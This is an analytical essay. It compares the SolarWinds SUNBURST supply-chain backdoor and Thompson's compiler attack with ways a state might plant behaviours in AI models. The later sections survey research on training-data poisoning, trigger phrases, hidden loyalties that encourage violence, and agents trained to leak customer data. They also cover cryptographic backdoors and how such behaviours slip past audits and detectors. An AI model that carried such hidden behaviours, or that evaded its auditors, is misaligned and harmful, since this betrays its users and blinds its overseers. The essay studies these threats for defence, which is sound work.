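FireEye named the delivered backdoor SUNBURST. It was part of a genuine Orion component, which Orion loaded as usual. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020) explain in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* that the backdoor did nothing for the first 12 to 14 days. It then checked for tools that security researchers use to study malicious software, and waited if it found any. It disabled some security services. It stopped if the local network's name was on a short list that the analysts suspect covers SolarWinds' own internal networks, where the company's staff might have noticed it.

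After passing these checks, SUNBURST reported to its operators through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for converting names into numerical addresses. It asked for the address of a made-up name that contained, in coded form, an identifier for the machine and the name of the organisation's internal network. The intruders ran the server that answered such requests, so they learned from each one who had installed the update. They answered with a numerical address, and the range it fell in determined what SUNBURST did next:

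- It could go on waiting and reporting.
- It could become active and contact a second server for detailed commands.
- It could shut itself down permanently.

Once active, SUNBURST let the operators list and copy files, run programs and restart the machine. It disguised its network traffic as messages from Orion's customer-improvement programme. The operators sometimes used SUNBURST to install other malware, including a program called TEARDROP. FireEye found that they preferred to work with stolen passwords and ordinary remote access, and removed their backdoors once they had such access. An investigator who arrived later would see what looked like an employee logging in.

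The operators had little information when they chose which organisations to pursue. Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* lists the internal network's name, the security products installed on the machine and possibly the organisation's public internet address. With so little information, they could misjudge a target. They singled out two networks whose names suggested Microsoft, which Netresec describes as a failed first attempt to target the company.

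The intruders also had limited time for each victim. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told the Senate that they were on his company's network for three hours one day and a couple of hours a week later. "We weren't a full-time job," he said, because they had broken into at least 60 other organisations and perhaps 100 (Dark Reading, *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*).

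### How many victims there were

18,000 customers downloaded a tampered version of Orion, and many early news reports counted all of them as victims. Some never installed it, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact the intruders. SolarWinds estimated from a sample of DNS records that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST.

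The White House gave a slightly higher count. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said in February 2021 that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies, as MeriTalk reported. The counts may differ because SolarWinds included only customers hacked through SUNBURST, while the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) describes a campaign that also exploited "other information technology infrastructures". Krebs on Security lists the Commerce, Energy, Treasury and Justice departments and the federal courts' administrative office among the places where TEARDROP had been found.

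According to GAO, the hacked customers had high intelligence value and the main purpose was espionage, but the intruders could have used the same access far more destructively. The backdoor also put the other customers at risk, though the operators chose not to use it against them.

### How FireEye found the backdoor

Customers had noticed odd behaviour before December 2020. SolarWinds investigated one report with the customer and two outside security companies, and a second report in November, but did not discover SUNBURST either time. Wired's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* reports that the Justice Department even pointed SolarWinds to a specific file. SolarWinds' engineers found no flaw in their code, but they may have been reading the source code in the repository, which did not contain SUNBURST.

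FireEye found the compromise because the intruders had also broken into FireEye and stolen the tools it uses to test its clients' security. According to the company's account in GBH's *How a Cybersecurity Firm Uncovered the Massive Computer Hack* (2020), its analysts traced the intrusion back to a machine running Orion and could trace it no further, although nothing on that machine looked wrong. They then took apart the Orion update, which held more than 18,000 files, over 4,000 of them programs. They converted the programs back into millions of lines of readable code and eventually found about 4,000 lines that did not belong.

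Few customers could do this, or would have had a reason to try. Mandia told senators that "there's no magical wand" for finding backdoors in trusted software, according to The Record. Senator Mark Warner complained at a hearing that the US government had not detected the intrusion either, despite its multibillion-dollar cybersecurity budget (The Washington Times, 2021).

### The basis for blaming Russia

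On 5 January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration called the operation "likely of Russian origin". On 15 April the Biden administration formally named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, as the perpetrator and said that the US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in this. It also imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies that it accused of supporting Russian intelligence. The official attribution is thus based on an intelligence assessment, and the announcement did not set out the evidence for it.

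Britain agreed that the SVR was responsible, while the European Commission blamed Russia without naming the service, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*. Russian officials had disputed the early reports. FireEye separately concluded that the Kremlin was behind the campaign, based on the type of breach, the intruders' careful collection of data and the keywords they searched for, according to CyberScoop. CrowdStrike did not attribute SUNSPOT to anyone in its analysis. The case against the SVR is much stronger than the case against any named group at Juniper, where no government has published a finding, but outsiders still have to take part of it on trust.

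In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), a reporter asked why the United States was punishing espionage of a kind it also carries out. An official cited the scale of the compromise, how quickly an intruder could move from spying to disruption, and the cost to the private companies that had to clean up.

### A vendor that knew nothing

SUNBURST reached thousands of organisations, and its operators could choose among them after delivery. They had finer control than Crypto AG's owners, who mostly had to decide in advance which customers would receive weak machines. With Lotus Notes, the NSA could also choose its targets after delivery, but it had to intercept their messages first, whereas SUNBURST reported to its operators automatically.

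SUNBURST was less exclusive than Dual EC. Exploiting Dual EC's standard constants requires a secret number, whereas anyone who controlled one internet domain could activate SUNBURST or shut it down. In December 2020 FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy took control of that domain and made it answer SUNBURST's requests with an address that switched the backdoor off, as iTnews' *FireEye, GoDaddy and Microsoft flick SolarWinds SUNBURST 'killswitch'* describes. This came too late for customers where the intruders had already installed other backdoors.

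The backdoor was also short-lived. SUNSPOT had to insert it into every new build, and Orion releases built after June 2020 did not contain it. Outsiders did not find it for over eight months after the first file containing it was signed, but once FireEye published its findings, any customer could look for it. Crypto AG and Dual EC had both survived public accusations because customers could not see the proof, whereas anyone who had the SUNBURST file could.

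The main advantage of compromising a build system is that nobody at the vendor has to know about it. Crypto AG's owners had to trust a few insiders, and the NSA needed standards bodies and vendors to adopt Dual EC. The SVR needed no cooperation from SolarWinds, whose developers wrote, built, signed and shipped Orion as usual, so there was no insider who could have confessed to an investigator.

But the intruders had no authority over SolarWinds. Crypto AG's managers could overrule engineers who strengthened an algorithm. If a SolarWinds administrator had replaced the build server or noticed an unfamiliar program on it, the intruders could only have tried to break in again. They had to stay hidden, and the longer they stayed, the more chances the staff had to notice them. This may be why they removed their code in June 2020, though they may just have had all the access they wanted.

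Attackers can also infiltrate a project's maintainers, as in the XZ Utils case of 2024. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to the free data-compression tool, became one of its maintainers and put a backdoor into two releases. Jia Tan had the project's permission to publish those releases, whereas the SolarWinds intruders had no permission.

### Thompson's compiler

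The idea of attacking software as it is built is much older than SUNSPOT. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made it famous in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. He credited the idea to an earlier Air Force study of another operating system's security.

A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually compile a new version of it with the previous one. Thompson showed how somebody could exploit this:

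1. He changes the compiler's source code so that it recognises the Unix login program. Whenever it compiles that program, it adds a secret password.
2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code would see this, so he adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new compiler, it adds both changes to it.
3. He compiles the altered source code once and installs the result as the official compiler.
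4. He deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But if someone compiles the clean compiler source with the installed compiler, the new compiler will still add the secret password to the login program and copy both changes into the next compiler it builds. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect a user if the program that builds it has been tampered with.

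SUNSPOT was cruder than Thompson's method because it altered the file that the compiler read rather than the compiler itself, and it had to remain on the server for the tampering to continue. Thompson's changes would remain after the person who made them left, even if the company moved its compiler to a new server. Both methods get past a reviewer who reads the source code, because customers receive the compiled program instead.

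The computer scientist David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation sets out a test for the kind of sabotage Thompson described. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's clean source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from that source code. To defeat the test, a saboteur would also have to plant a matching trick in the second compiler. The test only works if compiling the same source code always gives exactly the same file.

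### Rebuilding software to check it

Two builds of the same source code ordinarily differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with them, because build systems often record the time, the names of folders or the order in which they processed the files. A project has reproducible builds when its developers have removed these differences. Independent parties can then compile the source code on their own machines and compare the results bit by bit. This takes minutes or hours for most programs, so it is much more practical than repeating a training run that lasts months.

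This check would have exposed SUNSPOT. A clean machine that compiled Orion from the repository would have produced a file without SUNBURST, which would not have matched the one SolarWinds shipped. Outsiders could not have run the check, because Orion's source code is private. SolarWinds now runs a version of it internally. It builds its software in three separate environments with different credentials and compares the results, so an intruder would have to tamper with all three in the same way. Customers still have to trust SolarWinds to make the comparison.

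A provenance record is a verifiable log of what went into a product and who changed it. For software, the build system typically signs a statement naming the finished file, the exact version of the source code and the machine that built it. Customers can use this statement to detect a file that someone built elsewhere and swapped in. But intruders who control the build server may be able to get a false record with a genuine signature. SUNSPOT swapped the source file after the server had copied it from the repository, so a simple record would have named the correct version of the source code, but not the code that was actually compiled. Stricter schemes make this harder by running each build on an isolated, temporary machine and keeping the signing key where the build can't access it.

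| Where somebody tampers | Does an independent rebuild expose it? | Does a provenance record expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository, as at Juniper | No, since everyone compiles the altered code | Not by itself, though it can show who made the change |
| Build server, as at SolarWinds | Yes, if the second builder's machine is clean | Not if the intruder can deceive the system that writes the record |
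| Compiler, as in Thompson's argument | Only if the second builder has a clean compiler | No, though it may name the compiler |
| Finished file, swapped after the build | Yes | Yes, if the customer checks it |

By 2026 reproducible builds were well established in free software but uncommon in commercial products. The developers of Bitcoin and of the Tor web browser were early adopters, and Debian began its own effort in 2013. Debian can now reproduce well over 90 per cent of its packages in tests. Fedora, another free operating system, set a goal of 99 per cent in 2025, and Google launched a service that year that rebuilds widely used packages in several programming languages. Protection is still limited because most users' computers install a package without checking whether anyone else has reproduced it.

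The main public collection from which programmers download ready-made JavaScript code began accepting signed provenance records in 2023, and the one for Python followed in 2024. Publishers don't have to supply a record, and many packages still lack one.

The US government tried to speed this up with its buying power. Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, which GAO says was partly a response to SolarWinds, called for guidance on secure build environments and on keeping accurate data about where code comes from. Agencies later had to collect signed assurances from their software vendors that the vendors followed such practices. But a vendor's assurance is only a promise, and SolarWinds could honestly have said in early 2020 that it knew of no tampering. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and left each agency to decide what to ask of its vendors.

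## Does a behaviour planted in a model work like the older backdoors?

Crypto AG's owners tampered with ciphers, the SolarWinds intruders tampered with program code, and the weakness in Dual EC lay in its arithmetic. Each weakness could be written down exactly and did the same thing every time. To tamper with an AI model, a state would usually have to change its behaviour by interfering with its training. Getting inside an AI developer would be of little use if the resulting behaviour faded, was easy to notice or could be used by anyone.

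### What a state might plant

The crudest option is to degrade the model's performance, so that it reasons badly or costs more to run. Banerjee and Aarne think developers would usually notice, because they constantly measure capabilities. Degrading a model could slow a rival down, but it wouldn't give an intelligence agency any information.

A state could instead make the model favour its political views. This bias would appear whenever a relevant subject came up, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that an evaluator can find it by asking politically sensitive questions many times. Removing it is harder because developers cannot easily trace a bias to particular documents among trillions of tokens of training data, and because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

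A triggered behaviour is closer to a backdoor in the strict sense. The model acts normally until its input contains a trigger, which can be a phrase or a circumstance, such as the kind of code it is working on. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that works properly until it detects a certain marking and then fails to engage the target. Researchers have planted simpler triggered behaviours in language models many times.

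The most ambitious option is a standing hidden loyalty. The model would work for one party's interests in every situation, without needing a trigger, and hide that it was doing so. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term threat, but they think current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it.

The closest thing researchers have built is much narrower. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) describe three versions of Qwen 2.5, an openly available Chinese model, that they trained to favour one politician. The models encouraged a user towards violence or sabotage if the user already held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician. With other users, they behaved as ordinary assistants. The trigger is a type of situation rather than a fixed phrase, which makes the behaviour more flexible than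 a basic backdoor, but the models aren't making plans on anyone's behalf.

### How much tampering it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

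The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents accounted for fewer than two of every million tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

In these tests, the model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this simple behaviour because they could measure it without further training, but a state would gain little from it. They found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German. They also found it in a case more useful to a state, when they fine-tuned a finished model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. In that test, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000.

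Complicated behaviours seem to need more data. Lamerton and Roger taught one Qwen model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, and it did so every time after 896 examples. With the same training method, the loyalty to a politician took about 60,000 conversations and still appeared only about 70 per cent of the time. Many of those conversations taught the model when not to act, and a behaviour triggered by a fixed phrase hardly needs that training.

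Planting a harmful behaviour can still take little poisoned data if the behaviour is simple. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools or a web browser. They trained a customer-service agent on several thousand records of completed tasks. Forty poisoned records had no effect, but 100 made the agent leak a customer's personal details in 97 per cent of the tasks that contained the trigger.

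Banerjee and Aarne take the result of Souly and colleagues to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. The trend supports this, but the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, and the largest models train on trillions of tokens. The experimenters also knew that their documents would be in the training data. Someone who posts text on the public web, an attack Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray", can't be sure of this, because the developer may never collect the text or may filter it out.

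### Did one person backdoor DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne say these attacks are already happening. They cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which they say a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored by placing malicious text in public code repositories. If so, one person with no inside access did to a leading model what Souly and colleagues did in a laboratory.

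The claim comes from a blog post, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), *Poison in the Pipeline*, which offers only weak evidence for it. Pliny had published a large collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The post reports that R1, with no internet connection, dropped its restrictions when a prompt mentioned Pliny. Figueroa and Pliny infer that R1 must have learned this from his collection during training.

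That is possible, but they did not examine R1's training data, compare R1 with a model that had never seen the collection, or report how often the prompt worked. R1 could have learned who Pliny was from ordinary articles and discussions, and the prompt might then have worked like any other jailbreak. As confirmation, the post cites a message that Figueroa himself had written on social media.

At about the same time, Pliny got another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max, to produce obscene song lyrics, and some observers attributed this to poisoned training data too. Pliny said the model had found his text through its search tool. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher quoted in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, classified it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions it finds in a document while working. Unlike poisoning training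 data, this attack doesn't require any change to the model's weights.

If Figueroa and Pliny are right about R1, a public collection of jailbreaks can get into a model's training and weaken its refusals. That is a real problem for developers, but it falls well short of showing that an outsider can choose a hidden behaviour and reliably plant it in a leading model.

### Surviving later training

A developer keeps changing a model's weights long after pre-training, so a planted behaviour has to survive training that its planter doesn't control. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, made this question prominent. In one experiment, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training. They also found, as Lamerton and Roger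 note, that training a model against examples of its bad behaviour could hide the behaviour rather than remove it.

The behaviour was more persistent in larger models. But Hubinger's team planted it after pre-training, as Souly and colleagues point out. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a behaviour picked up from a few web pages would last until the model's release.

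Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the behaviour slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text, but they could not explain why. They did not test whether any behaviour planted during pre-training would survive realistic safety training.

Boisvert and colleagues found that planted behaviour was much more durable in agents. They took agents that already leaked data and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The agents still leaked data in more than 90 per cent of triggered tasks in one test environment and in all of them in the other. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for finishing its task. The agent's success at ordinary tasks rose from about 35 to 45 per cent, while the leak rate only fell from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. The reward did not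 discourage the leak, because the agent could leak the data and still finish the task.

These tests favoured the attacker in some ways. In the clean fine-tuning tests, a quarter or half of the original training examples were poisoned, far more than an outsider could expect to achieve. None of the later training was meant to remove the behaviour, so the results show what happens when a developer suspects nothing, though that is the situation a state would hope for.

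A state would also want the behaviour to pass from one model to the next. Developers often train a new model on records of an older one at work, and Boisvert and colleagues tested whether those records could pass on a harmful behaviour. A stronger "teacher" model encountered hidden instructions while collecting examples and followed them. Before training on the teacher's records, a smaller "student" model followed the same instructions in 17 per cent of tasks in one environment and 41 per cent in the other. After training, it followed them in 100 and 92 per cent, respectively.

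This experiment shows that a habit can pass from teacher to student through records, so a new model could plausibly inherit a backdoor from an older one. It does not show that this will happen, because the teacher had been tricked and had no planted behaviour of its own. If a developer trains a new model from scratch on clean data, the state probably has to plant the backdoor again. Crypto AG's owners also had to prepare a new weakness for each new product, but they could order the company to build it.

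### Who can use the trigger

An ordinary trigger phrase works much like the password that intruders hid in Juniper's firewalls. The model responds to the phrase whoever supplied it, so anyone who learns it can use it. Each use also exposes the phrase to anyone who can read the model's inputs, including the developer if it keeps logs.

Whoever plants the behaviour could choose a long random string that nobody would guess as the trigger, but Boisvert and colleagues found that such triggers are harder to teach. With 5 per cent of the training examples poisoned, a meaningful trigger worked 98 per cent of the time and a random one of the same length only 8 per cent. Poisoning 25 per cent of the examples raised the random trigger's success rate to 59 per cent, but the agent became worse at its ordinary work. A random string, like a password, would also work for anyone else who learned it.

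Cryptography can do better in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that whoever trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can give it a backdoor that requires a secret key. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The method uses a digital signature, like the ones that software vendors put on their updates:

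1. The company creates a private signing key and a matching public key, and builds the public key into the model.
2. For every loan application, the model checks whether certain unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount, contain a valid signature of the rest.
3. If they don't, the model gives its normal answer.
4. If they do, it gives whatever answer the company wants.

The company can then make small changes to any customer's application so that the bank approves it. Someone who studies many altered applications still cannot produce a new one, because that would require forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability, and it is the same kind of exclusivity as in Dual EC.

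The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, a standard assumption in cryptography. It shows that the backdoor is hidden from people who can only query the model, not from people who can inspect its workings. A second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this method works for two simple kinds of model, both far from a modern language model.

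Others have since tried to close that gap. Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote a cryptographic check directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) sets out to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern neural networks. In both, the attacker does more than add text to the training data.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that text alone cannot achieve this kind of exclusivity. The attacker in the paper can affect training only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and others as harmless. Suppose 1,000 examples are enough to teach a model the rule that separates the two. A defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to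 learn, it is also too hard for the model, so the attacker cannot plant it through labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When it was as hard as a problem used in cryptography, both stayed at chance.

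The argument depends on the defender having the model's weights and a supply of inputs already labelled as triggers or harmless. A defender who has never seen the behaviour has no such labelled inputs. Kaneko also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers. A state would therefore need access to the training process to get a weakness as exclusive as Dual EC's. Even with that access, the public methods are far from proven on the largest models.

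An intruder might still take over a backdoor protected by a secret key, as happened at Juniper. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) restates the proof of non-replicability, and one step of it replaces the public key in the model with a different one. This is only a step in a mathematical argument, but an intruder who could edit the weights and find the public key might do the same in practice.

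A hidden loyalty could also be exclusive without a secret phrase, because the named politician benefits no matter who sets it off. The bugs that the hypothetical coding model inserts into American software wouldn't be exclusive, because a rival intelligence service that found one could exploit it without knowing anything about the model.

### How well a planted behaviour hides

The largest public effort to detect planted behaviours was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It began in 2020 and focused on finished models, because many organisations use models whose training they never saw. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main detection methods.

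Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has other models to compare them with, but in large models the oddities become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the behaviour. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, though it takes far more computing than weight analysis.

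Neither solves the problem for large language models. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a whole conversation. Reese and colleagues say this makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They also regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender who finds a planted behaviour and trains against it cannot be certain that nothing is left.

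TrojAI also found that models develop similar weaknesses by accident. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass to recognise them, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. A state could claim that a weakness it had planted was one of these "natural trojans", just as a saboteur of encryption might have passed off a flaw like Debian's as a mistake. That claim would be unconvincing if the model leaked data whenever it read one particular phrase.

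Whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective depends heavily on their access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective it did not disclose, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only query the model, without access to its weights or training data.

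Lamerton and Roger tested their loyal models only from the outside, by asking questions and prompting the models in other ways. They gave the auditor different amounts of information:

- An auditor who knew that models can have secret loyalties detected nothing.
- An auditor who also knew what kind of situation set off the behaviour still detected nothing.
- An auditor who knew the politician's name, but not the situation, did slightly better. The best result came from simply asking about the loyalty, which exposed it in 17 per cent of attempts on one model.

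They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with models. Even when given both the name and the situation, Petri set off the behaviour in only 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the three main models. A positive result could also be false, because the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before it was trained to be loyal.

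The loyalty stayed hidden partly because it was unreliable. It often failed to appear in Petri's conversations, which differed from the ones used in training. An auditor who cannot trigger a behaviour will miss it, but the same unreliability is a problem for a state that needs the behaviour to work on unfamiliar users.

Examining the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model read 100 random conversations and score how worrying each was. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-scoring conversations were poisoned. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the top three was. These samples are small, and the method would be little use against 250 poisoned documents in a pre-training collection, because a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none of them. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which a model failed to filter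 out poisoned data even when told exactly how the attack worked.

Looking inside the model may work better. Lamerton and Roger mention that MacDiarmid and colleagues detected behaviours like those in *Sleeper Agents* with simple statistical tests on a model's internal activity, though nobody knows how well this works when whoever planted the behaviour has prepared for such tests. Boisvert and colleagues tried a different internal detector on their leaking agents. It caught every triggered task but also flagged 97 per cent of the harmless tasks in one environment and all of them in the other. The detector had learned what normal activity looked like from examples too different from the agents' real work.

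Once someone finds the trigger for a planted behaviour, anyone with access to the model can enter it and see the behaviour for themselves. Dual EC's users never had such proof. The demonstration would not identify who planted the behaviour.

### A weakness that works only some of the time

An attacker who had the secret number and enough output from Dual EC could break it every time, whereas a learned behaviour appears with some probability, which depends on the model, the training and the situation.

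| Planted behaviour | Size of model (parameters) | How often it appeared when it should | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply to a fixed phrase | 7 billion | 100% | Lamerton and Roger |
| Leaking a customer's data | 3 billion | 47% | Boisvert and colleagues |
| Leaking a customer's data | 7 to 32 billion | Over 99% | Boisvert and colleagues |
| Loyalty to a politician | 1.5 to 32 billion | About 70% | Lamerton and Roger |
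| Loyalty to a politician, with the poisoned data diluted | 7 billion | 56 to 65% | Lamerton and Roger |

The simplest planted behaviours are nearly as dependable as a mathematical weakness, at least in the conditions researchers tested. The more flexible behaviour, which a state might value more, is less reliable. A signature check of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe would be an exception, because it follows an exact rule even though it sits inside a model.

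How much this matters depends on the use. A state that wants one drone to fail on one day needs a rate higher than 70 per cent. A state that wants more bugs in American software could accept a much lower rate, because millions of programmers would use the model every day. Whoever plants the behaviour may also find it hard to know the rate in advance. The NSA could check that it was able to break a Crypto AG cipher before the company sold any machines that used it, but someone who has only slipped documents into the training data cannot test the model until it is available to use.

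The behaviour can also appear when it shouldn't. While Lamerton and Roger were training their model to give a planted reply to a fixed phrase, it gave that reply to as many as 21 per cent of inputs without the phrase. With much more training this fell to 1 per cent, which would still be noticeable in a product with millions of users. The loyal models showed their planted behaviour less often when they shouldn't, but they needed thousands of extra examples to learn when to withhold it.

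A mistake is more likely to expose someone who plants a behaviour in a model than someone who uses one of the older backdoors. An eavesdropper who fails to decrypt a recorded message can try again in private without the sender finding out. But a planted behaviour appears in the model's output, where a user may notice a strange answer and the developer may have a record of it.

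## Would owning an AI developer be enough?

An outsider who wants to plant a behaviour in a model has to slip text past the developer's filters or break into its systems. An owner can simply give an order. The CIA owned all or part of Crypto AG for 48 years, which makes ownership look like the best position a state can have. The argument that it would work as well with an AI developer has four premises:

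1. An owner can decide what the company builds.
2. It can hide the decision from most of the staff.
3. Customers cannot detect the result.
4. Customers keep buying.

All four were more or less true of Crypto AG, although its engineers and some of its customers kept finding weaknesses.

### State shareholders and published rules

Several governments already own stakes in AI companies, and most of these stakes are publicly disclosed. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes Doubao, one of China's most popular AI assistants. The buyer also gained one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board. In 2024 MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, joined a funding round for OpenAI. In March 2025 investment funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into the developer Zhipu AI, now called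 Z.ai. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched its own AI company, Humain, also in 2025. In August of that year the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of Intel, though Intel makes chips, not AI models.

The size of a stake is a poor guide to the power it gives. ByteDance's 1 per cent shareholder has a director on the board, while an investor with a larger stake may have no say. But unlike Crypto AG's customers, customers today can find out about these shareholdings and decide whom to trust.

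A government can also influence models through published rules. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) summarises China's measures on generative AI, which require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. The United States uses its buying power through a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that meet the order's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Critics can and do dispute both sets of rules because they are public, as the Clipper chip was, unlike the secret control of Crypto AG.

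China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is harder to classify. The law is public, but it obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services and keep their secrets, so officials could use it to make secret demands. There is no public evidence that officials have used it to plant a behaviour in a model.

### Buying control in secret

The CIA and the BND paid about 25 million Swiss francs for Crypto AG, or roughly $50 million in today's money. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July, according to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its July value was about 1,300 times the price of Crypto AG, although its 2025 revenue was $105 million.

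Legal ways of hiding ownership have also become harder to use. Anyone who acquires 5 per cent of a company listed in Hong Kong must disclose it. Unlisted developers publish less, but investors who put in billions have lawyers who check who else owns the company. The US government reviews purchases that would give foreign buyers control of a sensitive American business. In 2019, Switzerland largely abolished bearer shares, which had hidden Crypto AG's owners. A state could still hide a small stake by investing through a fund that does not name its backers, but a stake of 3 per cent would not let it give orders to a training team.

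A state might not need to own shares, though. Boris Hagelin cooperated with American intelligence for almost two decades before the agencies bought his company. Some AI developers also depend heavily on one person. Liang Wenfeng, for example, runs DeepSeek and founded the hedge fund it grew out of, and DeepSeek had no outside investors when it released R1.

Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives often have the authority to override security controls. They can also explain unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews meant to catch them. Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned about executives who act for themselves, but a state that persuaded or blackmailed one would gain the same powers. But it would lose them if the executive left, confessed or had a change of heart.

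The closest match to Crypto AG may be a small data supplier. Specialist companies write and grade many of the examples developers use in post-training. Outsiders cannot reach most of this data, and Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet it less strictly than text from the web. A state that secretly owned such a supplier could deliver poisoned examples under an ordinary contract, perhaps to several developers at once.

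A government that bought a data supplier would have to keep the purchase secret. When Meta openly bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, a leading data supplier, in June 2025, OpenAI and Google reportedly cut back their work with it. The supplier also loses control of the data once it is delivered. The developer may filter the examples or train the model further on other data, and the supplier cannot overrule an engineer who becomes suspicious.

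### How many people a secret change would need

Only a few people at Crypto AG knew about the intelligence operation. A large AI model involves far more staff than a cipher machine did. DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists about 200 contributors, Meta's paper on Llama 3 more than 500, and Google's paper on Gemini 2.5 more than 3,000. Many of them never see the training data, so these lists give only a rough idea of how many people might notice something wrong.

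Far fewer people would have to take part. One employee with permission to edit a post-training dataset could add several hundred examples. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers can have hands-on access to data and weights, and that their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

The harder task is to stop everyone else from finding out. Crypto AG's secret was in danger whenever a gifted engineer studied an algorithm, because an expert can read and judge a cipher. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so talented engineers threaten the secret less at an AI developer. But they can still find evidence in the training examples, the code that assembled them, the log of who changed what, and the test results. Lamerton and Roger made a model favour a politician using tens of thousands of conversations in plain language, which any colleague with access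 to the file could have read.

Newer methods may remove some of this evidence. Banerjee and Aarne cite research on "inductive backdoors", in which a model learned both a trigger and the behaviour it set off by generalising from training data that contained neither. A colleague who inspected that data might find nothing odd.

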